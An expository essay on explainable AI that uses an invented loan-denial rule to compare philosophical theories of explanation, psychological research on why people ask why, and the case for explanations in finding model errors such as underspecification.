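# Why people seek explanations and the case for explainable AI

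## What an explanation is and what makes an AI system hard to explain

An explanation is an answer to a why or how question that tells someone what an outcome depended on. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to explain the outputs of artificial intelligence systems, such as why one refused a loan or read a scan as showing a tumour. Decades ago, researchers were already adding explanations to expert systems, which were programs that applied hand-written rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. Interest later declined but has since revived. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the revival to evidence that people were not taking up many AI applications, partly for ethical reasons and partly because they did not trust them.

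Researchers in explainable AI do not always agree on what an explanation is. Miller, a computer scientist who surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation, remarked that most work in the field relies on researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good one. McDonnell (2023) points out in *The Philosophy of X in XAI* that philosophers have not agreed on the necessary and sufficient conditions for being an explanation either. They do have several well-developed accounts, and a small invented case shows how these differ.

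A lender's system denies a loan if the applicant's income is below 30,000 a year, or if it is below 50,000 and the applicant lives in postcode P. It approves everyone else. The system denies a loan to a woman who earns 40,000 and lives in P, and she asks why.

| Income | Postcode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | P | denied |
| 40 | elsewhere | approved |
| 50 | P | approved |
| 35 | P | denied |
| 25 | P | denied |
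| 25 | elsewhere | denied |

"Your income was too low" is a true answer, because an income of 50 would have got her the loan. "You live in P" is also a true answer, because her present income would have been enough at another address. Someone given only one answer would not learn that the other factor mattered.

### Three accounts of explanation

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) treated explanation as a kind of deduction. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops briefly, then rises fast. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, leaving more room for the mercury, and it rises because the heat then reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. This explanation contains particular facts (a glass tube partly filled with mercury, hot water) and general laws (how glass and mercury expand,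 how slowly glass conducts heat), which together entail what happened. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The description of the event must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include general laws that the deduction needs, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful".

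On this view, explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether the deduction comes before or after the event. The loan case fits easily, at least if a lender's rule can stand in for a law. The refusal follows from the rule, an income of 40 and an address in P, so anyone who knew the rule could have predicted it.

The model counts too many deductions as explanations. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and the deduction seems to explain the shadow. But we can also use the same laws to deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow. This deduction meets all the model's conditions too, yet nobody thinks the shadow explains the pole's height. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives another example, from the philosopher Wesley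 Salmon. Men who regularly take birth control pills do not become pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he does not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills are not the reason he doesn't become pregnant. An account of the lender's system could easily have a similar fault. Suppose everyone in P happens to bank at the same branch, which nobody else uses. "Customers of that branch who earn under 50 get refused" would then predict the system's decisions without error, although the branch plays no part in them.

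The bad deductions lack the right kind of dependence, which James Woodward tries to define in his interventionist account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), C causes E on this account if some possible intervention on C would change E, or the probability of E, solely by changing C. An explanation then needs a true generalisation linking the two, E = f(C), and the actual value of C. It must also show how E would have differed had C taken other values, which Woodward calls answering "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". Making the flagpole taller would lengthen its shadow, but the pole does not grow when the shadow lengthens towards evening. John Jones would not become pregnant even if he stopped taking the pills, so they do not explain why he isn't pregnant.

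Dependence of this kind usually holds only within limits. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until it breaks. Woodward calls a relationship invariant if it holds under a range of interventions, and the loan rule shows why invariance matters to someone who wants to act on an explanation. Moving out of P turns a refusal into an approval for incomes from 30 up to just under 50, but an applicant in P on 25 gains nothing by moving. If the lender tells that applicant "your income is below 30" and their income then rises to 35, the lender will refuse them again, this time because of the postcode.

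McDonnell describes a worse version, in which a system rejects a candidate and the lender explains that the candidate's employment contract is too short. Because of biased historical data, the system would have rejected the candidate for their ethnicity anyway, so the explanation wrongly suggests that a longer contract would help. McDonnell's remedy is to state the alternative in the question: why did the system reject this candidate *rather than accept* them? The contract cannot be the whole answer, since changing it alone would not get the candidate accepted.

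McDonnell's remedy draws on a third account, which starts from the question and the person who asks it. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that an explanation answers a question of the form "why this, rather than those other possibilities?", and that the context determines both which possibilities are being compared and what kind of information is relevant. In his example, someone who asks why an electrical conductor is warped may want to know why this one is warped and not the one beside it, or why it is warped now and wasn't last week. They may want a cause or, in a power station where the shape serves some purpose, a function.

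Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen places no real limit on what may count as relevant. His definition would let someone invent a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. Van Fraassen's defenders can answer that accepted science rules such relations out, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the account then gives little guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. The objection counts against context as a complete theory of explanation, but not against the more modest point that the asker fixes the contrast. That point is compatible with Woodward's view that facts about the world settle whether a given factor made the difference.

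Peter Lipton put the contrastive idea in causal terms. His Difference Condition, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes, requires an answer to "why P rather than Q?" to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil. The refused applicant may have a colleague who also earns 40, lives across the river and got the loan. If she asks why the system refused her and not him, the answer must cite the postcode, because their incomes are the same. If she asks instead about a neighbour in the same postcode who earns 60 and got the loan, the answer must cite income, even though the rule and her file have not changed.

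People often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unspoken. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for either. Many authors in his survey hold that every why-question has a foil. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber disagree. They think people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, with no alternative in mind, and that these questions call for an answer that traces the causes without gaps.

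Contrast does not always narrow the answer to one cause. "Why did the system refuse me rather than approve me?" can be answered with income or postcode, so whoever replies has to select. Some selection is always necessary. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, which is always long and complicated. Miller found that people rarely if ever expect a complete cause. They select one or two causes from a very large number, with biases that psychologists have studied, and they find causes more satisfying than statistics. They also fit the choice to what they believe the listener already knows. A lender that replies "your income was too low" has therefore told the truth and been selective in a normal way, but it has chosen the cause less likely to bring a complaint.

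### Understanding, and the reasons for a decision

Understanding means grasping an explanation well enough to use it, for example to predict what would happen if something changed. The sense of understanding is the feeling of having done so, and people can have it without understanding. The applicant who hears "your income was too low" may feel that she understands the decision, but she will probably predict, wrongly, that her colleague across the river won't get a loan on the same salary.

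A correct explanation can also fail to help someone understand. An explanation of how the sun bends starlight, drawn from the equations of general relativity, may enlighten a physicist and mean nothing to anyone else. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, therefore treats truth and aid to understanding as separate criteria. He gives the example of teachers who begin with Newton's physics, which is strictly false, because students learn more from it than they would from relativity. Yao also stresses that an explanation's usefulness depends heavily on the person receiving it. A developer who wants to debug a model and a customer who wants to know what happened to her data need quite different things, so there may be no single text that is "the explanation" of a system's output.

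Explaining a decision is also different from justifying it. Miller, following other computer scientists, defines a justification as an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how anyone reached it. Suppose the lender writes that borrowers in P have defaulted more often than others. If true, this bears on whether the rule is sensible, but the applicant would not learn from it that the system used her postcode, or that an income of 50 would have overridden it.

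Philosophers draw a related distinction between motivating reasons, for which someone in fact made a decision, and normative reasons, which would justify it. A loan officer might refuse an applicant because he dislikes people from P, then write in the file that the repayments would take up too much of her income. If the repayments really are too high, he has recorded a good normative reason that was not his motivating one. Software has no motives in the ordinary sense, so the nearest counterpart to a motivating reason is whatever in the input and the computation produced the output. Decision subjects, the people a decision is about, often want both kinds of reason and use "why" to ask for either. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, separates two meanings of "why", "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because their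 designers needed them to be. Someone who asks "Why does the system use my postcode?" may mean either.

### Where opacity comes from

Two conditions on income and address are easy to follow once someone shows them to the applicant. Many systems are harder to follow, and a system is opaque to her, or a black box, when she cannot trace how it gets from input to output. Burrell's *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, a study of mechanisms such as spam filters, credit scoring and fraud detection, separates three sources of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third is the nature and scale of machine learning itself, which can make a system opaque even to its developers.

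The lender's rule can be opaque in the first two ways. The applicant can't read it if the lender keeps it as a trade secret, and she may not understand it if the lender publishes it as source code. Disclosure solves the first problem and a plain-language summary solves the second, but neither helps much with the third kind of opacity because of how trained systems are made.

In a conventional program someone has written each condition down. A reader can point to the place where the number 50 occurs, and can often find out who put it there and what for. In a neural network, the kind of system behind most recent progress in AI, programmers write the general structure and a training procedure, and the procedure sets the numbers that do the work. The network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function,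 so that its output is

y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the xs are the inputs, the ws the weights, b a constant and g a function whose graph is not a straight line. The result goes on to units in the next layer. Training starts from examples with known answers and adjusts the weights again and again to reduce the errors. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of connections. Nobody chose the individual values, and there is usually no one weight that stands for "lives in P".

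Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* explains why a complete list of a network's weights would not help much. In a linear formula, each input's contribution is independent of the others, but in a network the effect of changing one input depends on the values of all the rest. The loan rule is a small example, since a rise from 40 to 50 matters only in P. A table of six rows can show the pattern for two inputs, but thirty yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations, and the effect of changing one input may vary across them.

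Páez was answering Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who had argued in 2021 that complexity does not prevent explanation. They said that a network's output can be deduced from a list of every weight, connection and input value, as Hempel required, and that the length of the deduction makes no difference. Páez replies that the weights describe one custom-made artefact and lack the generality of a law. He adds that nobody can verify which of many equivalent settings of the weights produced a given output. This last argument is his weakest, because although training data may fail to single out one setting, a lender that runs a network has a particular set of weights and can read them off. His main complaint still holds. Erasmus and his colleagues are right that the deduction exists, but the applicant could not use it, because no person can carry it out or see in it what would have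 happened if she had lived at another address.

### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

One response is to replace opaque systems with interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly. Examples include the lender's rule, short decision trees and small scoring tables. But many developers believe simple models lose too much accuracy on tasks such as recognising images.

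The other response keeps the opaque system and adds a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that the system itself or a separate method produces afterwards. Such methods rely on being able to change a system's inputs without understanding its insides. For example, one can change the postcode, run the system again and see whether the answer changes. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to differ for the output to be different ("with an income of 50 you would have got the loan"). Feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates the opaque one, usually only for cases close to the one being explained. Explanations of single outputs are called "local", and explanations of a model's behaviour as a whole are called "global". Language models can also write out reasoning, known as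 a chain of thought, before they answer, and readers may be tempted to take it as an explanation of the answer.

An interpretable model is its own explanation, whereas a post hoc explanation is separate from the system and may not match it. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing its audience finds it. "Your income was too low" is faithful but incomplete. "Your credit history is too short" is unfaithful, because the rule does not use credit history, but an applicant who has only recently opened her first account may find it convincing. It would then be a rationalisation, a reason offered afterwards that makes the output look sensible but did not produce it. A printout of a network's weights is completely faithful but convinces nobody.

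A faithful explanation can also be unconvincing. "You live in P" is faithful, but it may strike the applicant as absurd because the rule itself is questionable. An explanation method tuned to please readers would tend to drop such answers. Miller writes that a less likely but more convincing explanation might serve better than the true cause when the purpose is to win a person's trust, and that the explainer's goal then differs from that of the person who wants to understand. A lender who wants the applicant's trust has good reason to mention the income and leave out the postcode, and the applicant has only the lender's letter to go on.

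## Why people seek explanations

The refused applicant in the loan example could want an explanation so that she can stop puzzling over the letter, get the loan next time, or find out whether the lender treated her fairly. Philosophers and psychologists have built general accounts of why people ask "why?" around motives like these, and they disagree about what a successful answer does. If people ask in order to end unpleasant doubt, a false answer that ends it may serve them as well as a true one, but it won't if they ask in order to change what happens next.

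### Relief from doubt and from the unfamiliar

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described belief as a calm state and a habit that guides action, and doubt as an irritation that people struggle to escape. He called this struggle "inquiry" and thought its only aim was to settle opinion. He pointed out that a firm belief satisfies people whether or not it is true, though they may suppose that they want a true one. He also thought that inquiry requires real doubt and that nobody can start one just by writing down a question.

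Peirce thought that only some beliefs will do, because others don't stay settled. A man can cling to his opinion and avoid everything that might disturb it, but he will meet people who disagree, and it will occur to him that their opinions are as good as his. A state can impose one creed, but it cannot regulate opinion on every subject, and some citizens will notice that other countries believe differently. Philosophers can adopt whatever seems agreeable to reason, but this makes belief a matter of fashion. Peirce preferred the method of science, in which something outside our thinking determines what we believe, so that everyone who investigates for long enough should reach the same conclusion. If the lender falsely tells the applicant that her credit history is too short, her doubt ends, but it comes back when she meets a customer with an equally short history who got the loan.

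In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that the unfamiliar brings danger and worry, and that our first instinct is to get rid of them. He argued that tracing something unfamiliar back to something familiar brings relief and a sense of power, so people act on the principle that any explanation is better than none. They come to prefer the kind of explanation that has relieved them fastest and most often. In his examples, a banker thinks at once of business and a Christian of sin. Nietzsche was less hopeful than Peirce, who expected doubt to return and correct a comforting mistake. He described a habit that grows stronger each time it brings comfort. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the author Annie Duke touched on a similar idea when they discussed conspiracy thinking as a sign of how uncomfortable people are with randomness.

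### Prediction and control

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik argued that explanation has a practical use. He proposed that an organism carries in its head a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions, tries out alternatives on the model, and so reacts to situations before they arise. On his account, a person reasons by translating outside events into words, numbers or other symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the result back into events, for example by building a bridge to the design she has calculated. The model need not look like the thing it represents. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a machine of pulleys, but it combined oscillations of different frequencies as tides do.

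Fritz Heider applied a similar idea to everyday life in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). He imagined finding sand on his desk and wanting to know where it came from. If it had fallen from a crack in the ceiling, and a weak wall had caused the crack, the explanation would matter to him because he could have the wall repaired. Heider thought people understand one another in the same way, by looking behind a passing action for lasting abilities, intentions and traits that help them anticipate what the person will do next. Scientific American's *Why We Wonder Why*, an interview with Lombrozo, likewise links explanations to having some control over one's life.

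People can sometimes predict an outcome without being able to control it. Everyone in postcode P happens to share a bank branch, so knowing the branch is enough to predict refusals but not to avoid them. Craik's model-builder might be content with the branch if she only wants a forecast. Heider would keep looking, since the applicant would gain nothing by changing banks.

### Learning and sense-making

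People are also bothered by puzzles and enjoy solving them. In *Explanation as Orgasm* (1998), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that this pleasure encourages people to build theories, much as orgasm encourages them to reproduce. People often have sex without thinking of children, and toddlers pull things apart without thinking of improving their theory of the world, but in both cases the reward promotes a result that evolution favoured. Sex often produces no child, and a satisfying explanation may be false, but Gopnik's account requires only that pursuing the feeling leads to better causal theories over the long run, above all in childhood.

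Lombrozo and Susan Carey (2006) were more specific about what the learning is good for. Their "explanation for export" hypothesis is that people favour explanations that carry information they can use in other cases. An explanation of why one person is allergic to cats, for example, is likely to reveal something about immune systems in general. Lombrozo and Carey tested the idea on explanations that cite a thing's function. They found that people tend to accept these when the function helped bring the thing about through a process that follows a predictable pattern. By this standard, "Our model gave you a score of 0.43" is a poor explanation, and the lender's full rule is a good one because the applicant could apply it to her neighbours or to herself in two years' time.

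Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and George Loewenstein, an economist, think people also value making sense of things for its own sake. *The under-appreciated drive for sense-making* (2016) treats sense-making as the search for a simpler description of the information one already has. For example, a list of fifty numbers is hard to remember until someone notices that it contains the even numbers from 2 to 100. Chater and Loewenstein suggest that evolution made people want such simplifications much as they want food, so people will spend time and money on them even when they have no use for the result. They use this drive to explain curiosity, boredom and the pleasure of art, and also why people who have a simple account of the world may avoid information that would spoil it. An applicant who wanted only to make sense of the lender's letter might well prefer "Your income was too low"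 to the lender's real rule, because it is simpler.

### Justifying oneself and judging others

These accounts could apply to a person living alone, but Bertram Malle argued in *How the Mind Explains Behavior* (2004) that people explain behaviour for a social purpose as well as to find meaning in it. He distinguished explaining an action by the person's reasons from explaining it by other causes. If a friend didn't reply to a message, "she wanted to end the conversation" gives a reason and "she had fallen asleep" gives a cause, and the choice between them determines whether anyone should be annoyed. The person explaining can use that choice to shift blame or to make someone look sensible.

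Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people give reasons mainly to justify themselves and convince others, and examine other people's reasons to decide whom and what to believe. Giving a reason also creates a commitment. A manager who says she rejected a candidate for lack of experience will find it awkward to hire someone less experienced a week later.

If Mercier and Sperber are right, people should be lenient with their own reasons and strict with everyone else's. Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested this in 2016. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then assessed arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was their own. Among those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written. They rejected it more often when their original answer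 had been wrong, so they weren't simply being hostile to strangers.

The social account places less weight on how a decision was made. A justification can persuade others and bind the person who gives it even if, like the loan officer's note about repayments, it played no part in the decision. Most experiments on explanation-seeking don't examine these social functions. Liquin and Lombrozo, in *A functional approach to explanation-seeking curiosity*, acknowledge that explanations can redirect blame, persuade or impress, but set these functions aside to study how people learn. Their results can therefore show that learning is one purpose of asking why, but not that it is the main one.

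### Which questions make people curious

People are choosy about what they want explained. Hardly anyone asks why a particular tree is 57 feet tall, but someone who believed the species never grows above 50 feet might. Lombrozo and fellow psychologist Emily Liquin argue that this choosiness is part of what makes explaining a good way to learn, a hypothesis they call "picky with a purpose". It leads to two testable predictions. People should be more curious about a why-question when the answer is likely to teach them something useful, and more satisfied with an explanation when it has taught them something useful.

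Lombrozo and Liquin restrict "useful" to learning why or how something happened, in a form that helps someone generalise or reach a goal. If the word meant "whatever makes people like an explanation", the hypothesis would be true by definition.

Liquin and Lombrozo's early experiments used questions that people had posted on the internet forum Explain Like I'm Five, such as why most pencils are yellow and why ice cubes crackle when someone pours liquid on them. In *Determinants and Consequences of the Need for Explanation*, they asked 72 American adults to rate how strongly each of eight questions demanded an explanation, on a seven-point scale. The participants then chose three of the eight to see answered. Each extra point raised the odds of choosing a question by about a fifth, even after allowing for how well people thought they already knew the answer.

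A second experiment, with 74 adults, examined what might explain these ratings. People's need for an explanation rose with how much they expected to learn (0.43 on a standardised scale where zero means no relation), how useful they expected the answer to be (0.39) and their surprise (0.34). They also felt more need when they thought the answer would be complex and would take an expert to give. A replication with 98 people produced similar figures.

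Participants' ratings of how easily they could imagine things being otherwise had almost no relation to the need for explanation (−0.04, and −0.007 in the replication). This counts against the philosopher Stephen Grimm's proposal that a fact calls for explanation when a contrasting possibility stands out, more than against the contrastive theory of explanation as a whole. Someone can easily imagine blue pencils without having them in mind, and a question may need a contrasting possibility to have a definite answer even if that possibility didn't make anyone curious.

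Liquin and Lombrozo later ran three studies of curiosity itself, with 867 participants. Expected learning and future usefulness were again the strongest predictors. Surprise, novelty and gaps in people's knowledge also predicted curiosity. Liquin and Lombrozo's *Explanation-Seeking Curiosity in Childhood* lists novelty and surprise among the triggers of children's why-questions too. In adults, however, these backward-looking triggers did not explain the effect of expected learning. People seem to respond to what they might gain from an answer as well as to how odd something is.

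Ratings of expected learning might still be wrong. Liquin, Frederick Callaway and Lombrozo therefore designed a task in 2020 for which a mathematical model could work out how much someone stood to learn. Such models use a quantity known as expected information gain, which for a question Q is usually

EIG(Q) = H(h) − Σₐ P(a) H(h | a),

where H measures a person's uncertainty about the possible hypotheses h, the as are the possible answers, and P(a) is the probability of each. Suppose the applicant thinks that her income, credit history, postcode and age are equally likely to have been decisive. Her uncertainty is then 2 bits. "Was it something about my finances?" would leave two candidates whichever answer she got, which is 1 bit, so the question has an expected gain of 1 bit. "Did the letter come by first-class post?" has a gain of zero. In the experiment, people were more curious about the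 answers to why-questions when the model predicted a higher gain. Curiosity therefore appears to track real opportunities to learn, at least in a task simple enough to model.

### Why a satisfying explanation may teach very little

The evidence on satisfaction is much weaker. *Motivated to learn* (Liquin and Lombrozo, 2022) compares two views of what satisfaction does. Satisfaction with an explanation might track how much it has taught us ("aligned motivation"), or it might just keep us asking questions ("brute motivation"). In the paper's analogy, our food cravings might be tuned to nutrition, so that we most enjoy what is best for us, or they might just make us eat, which keeps us alive as long as the food around us is reasonably nourishing.

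Liquin and Lombrozo had participants read real questions and answers from textbooks and popular books, for example on why some stars explode. Participants rated how satisfying each answer was, how much it had taught them and how useful it would be. They were more satisfied when they thought they had learned something useful. Three of the five studies also measured what participants had actually learned, with multiple-choice questions or by asking them to recall the explanation. The relation between actual learning and satisfaction was modest and inconsistent across these studies. How much participants thought they had learned also predicted their test results poorly.

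In another of the studies, participants took a fake test that supposedly identified the explanations from which they personally would learn most. The researchers then showed them a set of explanations, each randomly labelled with a "high" or "low" predicted level of learning. Participants judged that they had learned more from the "high" explanations and found them more satisfying. Because the labels were random, better explanations can't account for the difference. A further condition showed that finding an explanation satisfying also made people more likely to think it had taught them something. The two judgements can therefore reinforce each other even when neither has much basis.

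The same mechanism may explain a preference that psychologists had attributed to irrationality. People often rate an explanation of behaviour more highly if it mentions the brain, even when experts think the neuroscience adds nothing. Liquin and Lombrozo found that participants' belief that they had learned more from such explanations fully accounted for the preference. People were apparently right to look for learning in an explanation but were bad at judging whether they had learned anything. Liquin and Lombrozo conclude that their motivation is "imperfectly aligned".

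They argue that satisfaction could still have learning as its purpose, even though the two are only loosely tied, because it may not need to be accurate about any single explanation. People who want a satisfying explanation look for simple, broad patterns, which often exist, and they keep looking if they don't find one. Children who get an incomplete answer are more likely to ask for more information. In another study, children who had first tried to explain some observations later asked more informative questions and solved a causal problem more efficiently. The search could therefore help people learn in the long run even if the feeling at the end of it is unreliable, which is close to what Gopnik had argued.

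The reply is plausible, but Lombrozo and Liquin regard the long-run benefit as a matter for future research, and some of the evidence points the other way. Joseph Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder found in 2013 that asking people to explain what they were learning made them perform worse when the pattern had exceptions, because explaining led them to overgeneralise. Liquin and Lombrozo had also expected a satisfying answer to reduce curiosity about the original question. It did not, but it was associated with more curiosity about related questions. The reply also assumes that people can go on asking. A child can ask again and a scientist can run another experiment, but an applicant who gets one letter and no answer to her phone calls has no later chance to correct a mistake.

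Lombrozo wrote *Why We Ask Why* (October 2026) for general readers. The book's NetGalley page (2026) describes explanations as "mental acts that decide the future", which fits her emphasis on what people will do with an answer. In *What makes an explanation ring true even when it's not?*, an interview about the book with the behavioural scientist Katy Milkman (2026), Lombrozo discussed people's preference for simple explanations. Someone with blurred vision and an upset stomach might have one disease that causes both, or might be short of sleep and also have a stomach bug. A single cause is simpler but need not be more likely. If the disease affects one person in 1,000, while lack of sleep and the bug each affect one in 20 independently, one person in 400 will have both minor problems, making that combination more common than the disease. Lombrozo said that in most of the research people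 still lean towards the simpler explanation even when they have evidence about what is probable.

*Why We Ask Why* (2026) also appears to apply these ideas to machines. In an endorsement on Hachette's page for the book, the psychologist Paul Bloom says it warns of a world in which powerful AI systems work in ways that nobody can fully explain. Lombrozo's own research gives a reason for caution about explanations as a remedy. If a random label can make an explanation more satisfying, users' satisfaction with a system's explanations is poor evidence that they understand the system.

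### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand things before anyone has explained them. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), which reports twelve studies. In the first, 16 Yale graduate students learned what the levels of a seven-point scale meant, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, including how a zip, a flush toilet, a helicopter and a cylinder lock work. They wrote detailed step-by-step explanations of four of the items and rated their understanding again. They then answered a question that required a grasp of the mechanism, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards, and rated themselves a third time.

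Their ratings dropped after they tried to write an explanation, and stayed low after the test question. Ratings of their current understanding rose once they had read an expert's explanation, so they had evidently not just become more modest about everything. Later studies found the same drop in other groups of students. Rozenblit and Keil also used the procedure to test people's knowledge of countries' capitals, film plots and how to do tasks such as baking biscuits. Confidence fell much less for these, or not at all, so the illusion isn't just general overconfidence.

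Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes of the illusion. People can work out much of how a device works by looking at it, and they mistake this for something they already knew. The illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts. People may also know what each part does and assume they know how it does it. An explanation has no obvious end, so they may not notice that theirs is incomplete, whereas they would notice if they had forgotten how a film ends. They also seldom have to explain how anything works, so they seldom find out that they can't.

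Trying to explain something is therefore a useful test of understanding. Lombrozo (2017) observed in *Learning By Thinking* that people who attempt an explanation may discover that they understood the subject less well than they thought. Reading someone else's explanation doesn't test the reader this way. The applicant who accepts "your income was too low" will discover the gap in her understanding only if somebody asks her to predict the decision on her colleague across the river.

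The illusion may also cast doubt on how much understanding people need. Keil (2006) noted in *Explanation and Understanding* that explanations are always incomplete, and laypeople's often dramatically so. Most people still manage, partly because they can turn to others who know more. Someone with a broken lock needs a locksmith more than an understanding of how locks work. Similarly, a loan applicant might benefit more from having an expert inspect the lender's system than from receiving an explanation herself.

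Keil has since argued that something is lost when mechanisms are hidden. Random Lengths News' *BOOK REVIEW* (2026) describes his book *The Disappearance of Insight*, in which he suggests that sealed devices full of circuit boards deprive children of the chance to take things apart and learn how causes work. Some devices even mislead children, such as a toy saxophone whose notes get higher as the player moves down the keys, the reverse of a real saxophone. The reviewer sympathised with the thesis but complained that Keil hedges so much that readers finish the book little more convinced than they began. His argument differs in emphasis from the experiments of 2002 but is compatible with them, since seeing a machine's parts can lead people to think they understand it while also letting them check whether they do.

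### From the need for explanation to a requirement

Advocates of explainable AI often argue from such accounts that AI systems must be explainable. They reason that people seek explanations for a purpose, and that this purpose applies to AI decisions because they affect people's lives and surprise them. But "explainable" means something different for each purpose. The table shows what the refused applicant would need on each account.

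| Account | Purpose of asking why | What the lender would have to give her |
|---|---|---|
| Peirce | A belief that stays settled | An answer that later experience won't upset |
| Nietzsche | Relief from the unfamiliar | Any reason that sounds familiar |
| Craik and Heider | Prediction and control | What she would have to change, and within what limits |
| Gopnik; Lombrozo and Carey | Learning that carries over to other cases | The rule behind decisions like hers |
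| Chater and Loewenstein | A simple account of her experience | A short answer that fits what she knows |
| Malle; Mercier and Sperber | Justifying oneself and judging others | Reasons that the lender stands behind and she can dispute |

A single letter can pass some of these tests and fail others. The applicant learns one way to change the result from "With an income of 50 you would have got the loan", but because the letter leaves out the postcode, she can't use it to judge whether the lender is fair or to advise a friend who lives elsewhere. A full printout of the rule would let her predict every decision, but it would not commit the lender to any reason for having the rule. On Nietzsche's account, a false explanation could satisfy her, but it would defeat her purpose if she meant to act on it. An engineer building an explainable system has to know which of these purposes it should serve,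 and she can't determine that from experiments on curiosity.

Some purposes don't require an explanation. A loan applicant who wants to know how she would fare next year could use an online calculator that runs the lender's system on any income and address she types in. One who mainly wants the matter settled might prefer a second decision by a person. Lombrozo and Liquin accept that a neural network's accurate predictions may teach people something real without satisfying their wish for an explanation. To infer from people's purposes that AI should be explainable, one must also show that explanation serves those purposes better than the alternatives, which will be true for only some decisions.

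Wanting an explanation doesn't give someone a claim to one. Participants in Liquin and Lombrozo's experiments wanted to know why pencils are yellow, but pencil manufacturers don't owe them an answer. When participants rated how far a question "demands an explanation", they were rating how much a fact called for inquiry, not whether anyone had a duty to reply. Philosophical theories about when people ought to look for explanations also leave open whether anyone has a duty to provide them. Wong and Yudell, whom Liquin and Lombrozo discuss, hold that an event needs explaining when it doesn't fit one's map of the world. If a colleague wins the lottery the day after a fortune cookie said he would, other people have good reason to wonder how that happened, but he isn't obliged to give them an explanation.

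There are sometimes good reasons to withhold an explanation from people who badly want it. A candidate who loses an election may long to know why her neighbours voted against her, but the secret ballot exists partly so that she can't make them tell her. Someone may also deserve an explanation without seeking one. A loan applicant who assumes that banks always turn down people like her may not wonder why she was refused, but if the lender has used her postcode unfairly, her lack of interest does not excuse it. Whether the lender owes her an explanation depends on facts about the lender and the decision that she may not know, such as how much harm an undetected error would do and what power the lender has over her.

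## The practical case: finding and correcting errors

An error in the lender's system could harm thousands of applicants before anyone noticed it. Advocates of explainable AI argue that developers and auditors need explanations to find such errors, correct them and decide whether a system is fit to use. This argument doesn't depend on what the applicant wants or deserves to know, since an engineer can fix a fault without telling her anything.

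### What test scores leave out

Developers usually test a trained system on examples that they held back from training, and count how many it gets right. The argument for going further has four steps:

1. A test score shows how well a system did on the test cases.
2. Systems with equal scores can rely on different features of the input, and so give different answers in new kinds of case.
3. Knowing what a system relies on is therefore evidence about cases that nobody has tested.
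4. Explanations provide this knowledge, and show developers what to change.

The loan example illustrates the second and third steps, because the customers of one bank branch are exactly the people who live in P. Suppose the lender trains two networks to imitate its past decisions, and for incomes between 30 and 50 one uses the postcode and the other uses the branch. Both make the same decision on every past application, so no test on those applications can distinguish them. If the branch takes on customers from across the river, the network that uses the branch will start refusing people whom the lender's rule would approve. An engineer who knew that the network relied on the branch could have predicted these refusals.

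D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that the problem is common in practice. Training looks for a model f with a low expected error,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(X) is when the right answer is Y, and the average is over cases like those in the training data. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models with almost the same R(f). Nothing in the procedure then favours a model that will also do well elsewhere.

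In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of a standard image-recognition network on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. On ordinary test images the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated ones.

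They found something similar in ten models that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The models differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the models gave about equally trustworthy probabilities for the four familiar types of camera, but differed clearly on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could not have told from the ordinary test results which of the two would work better there.

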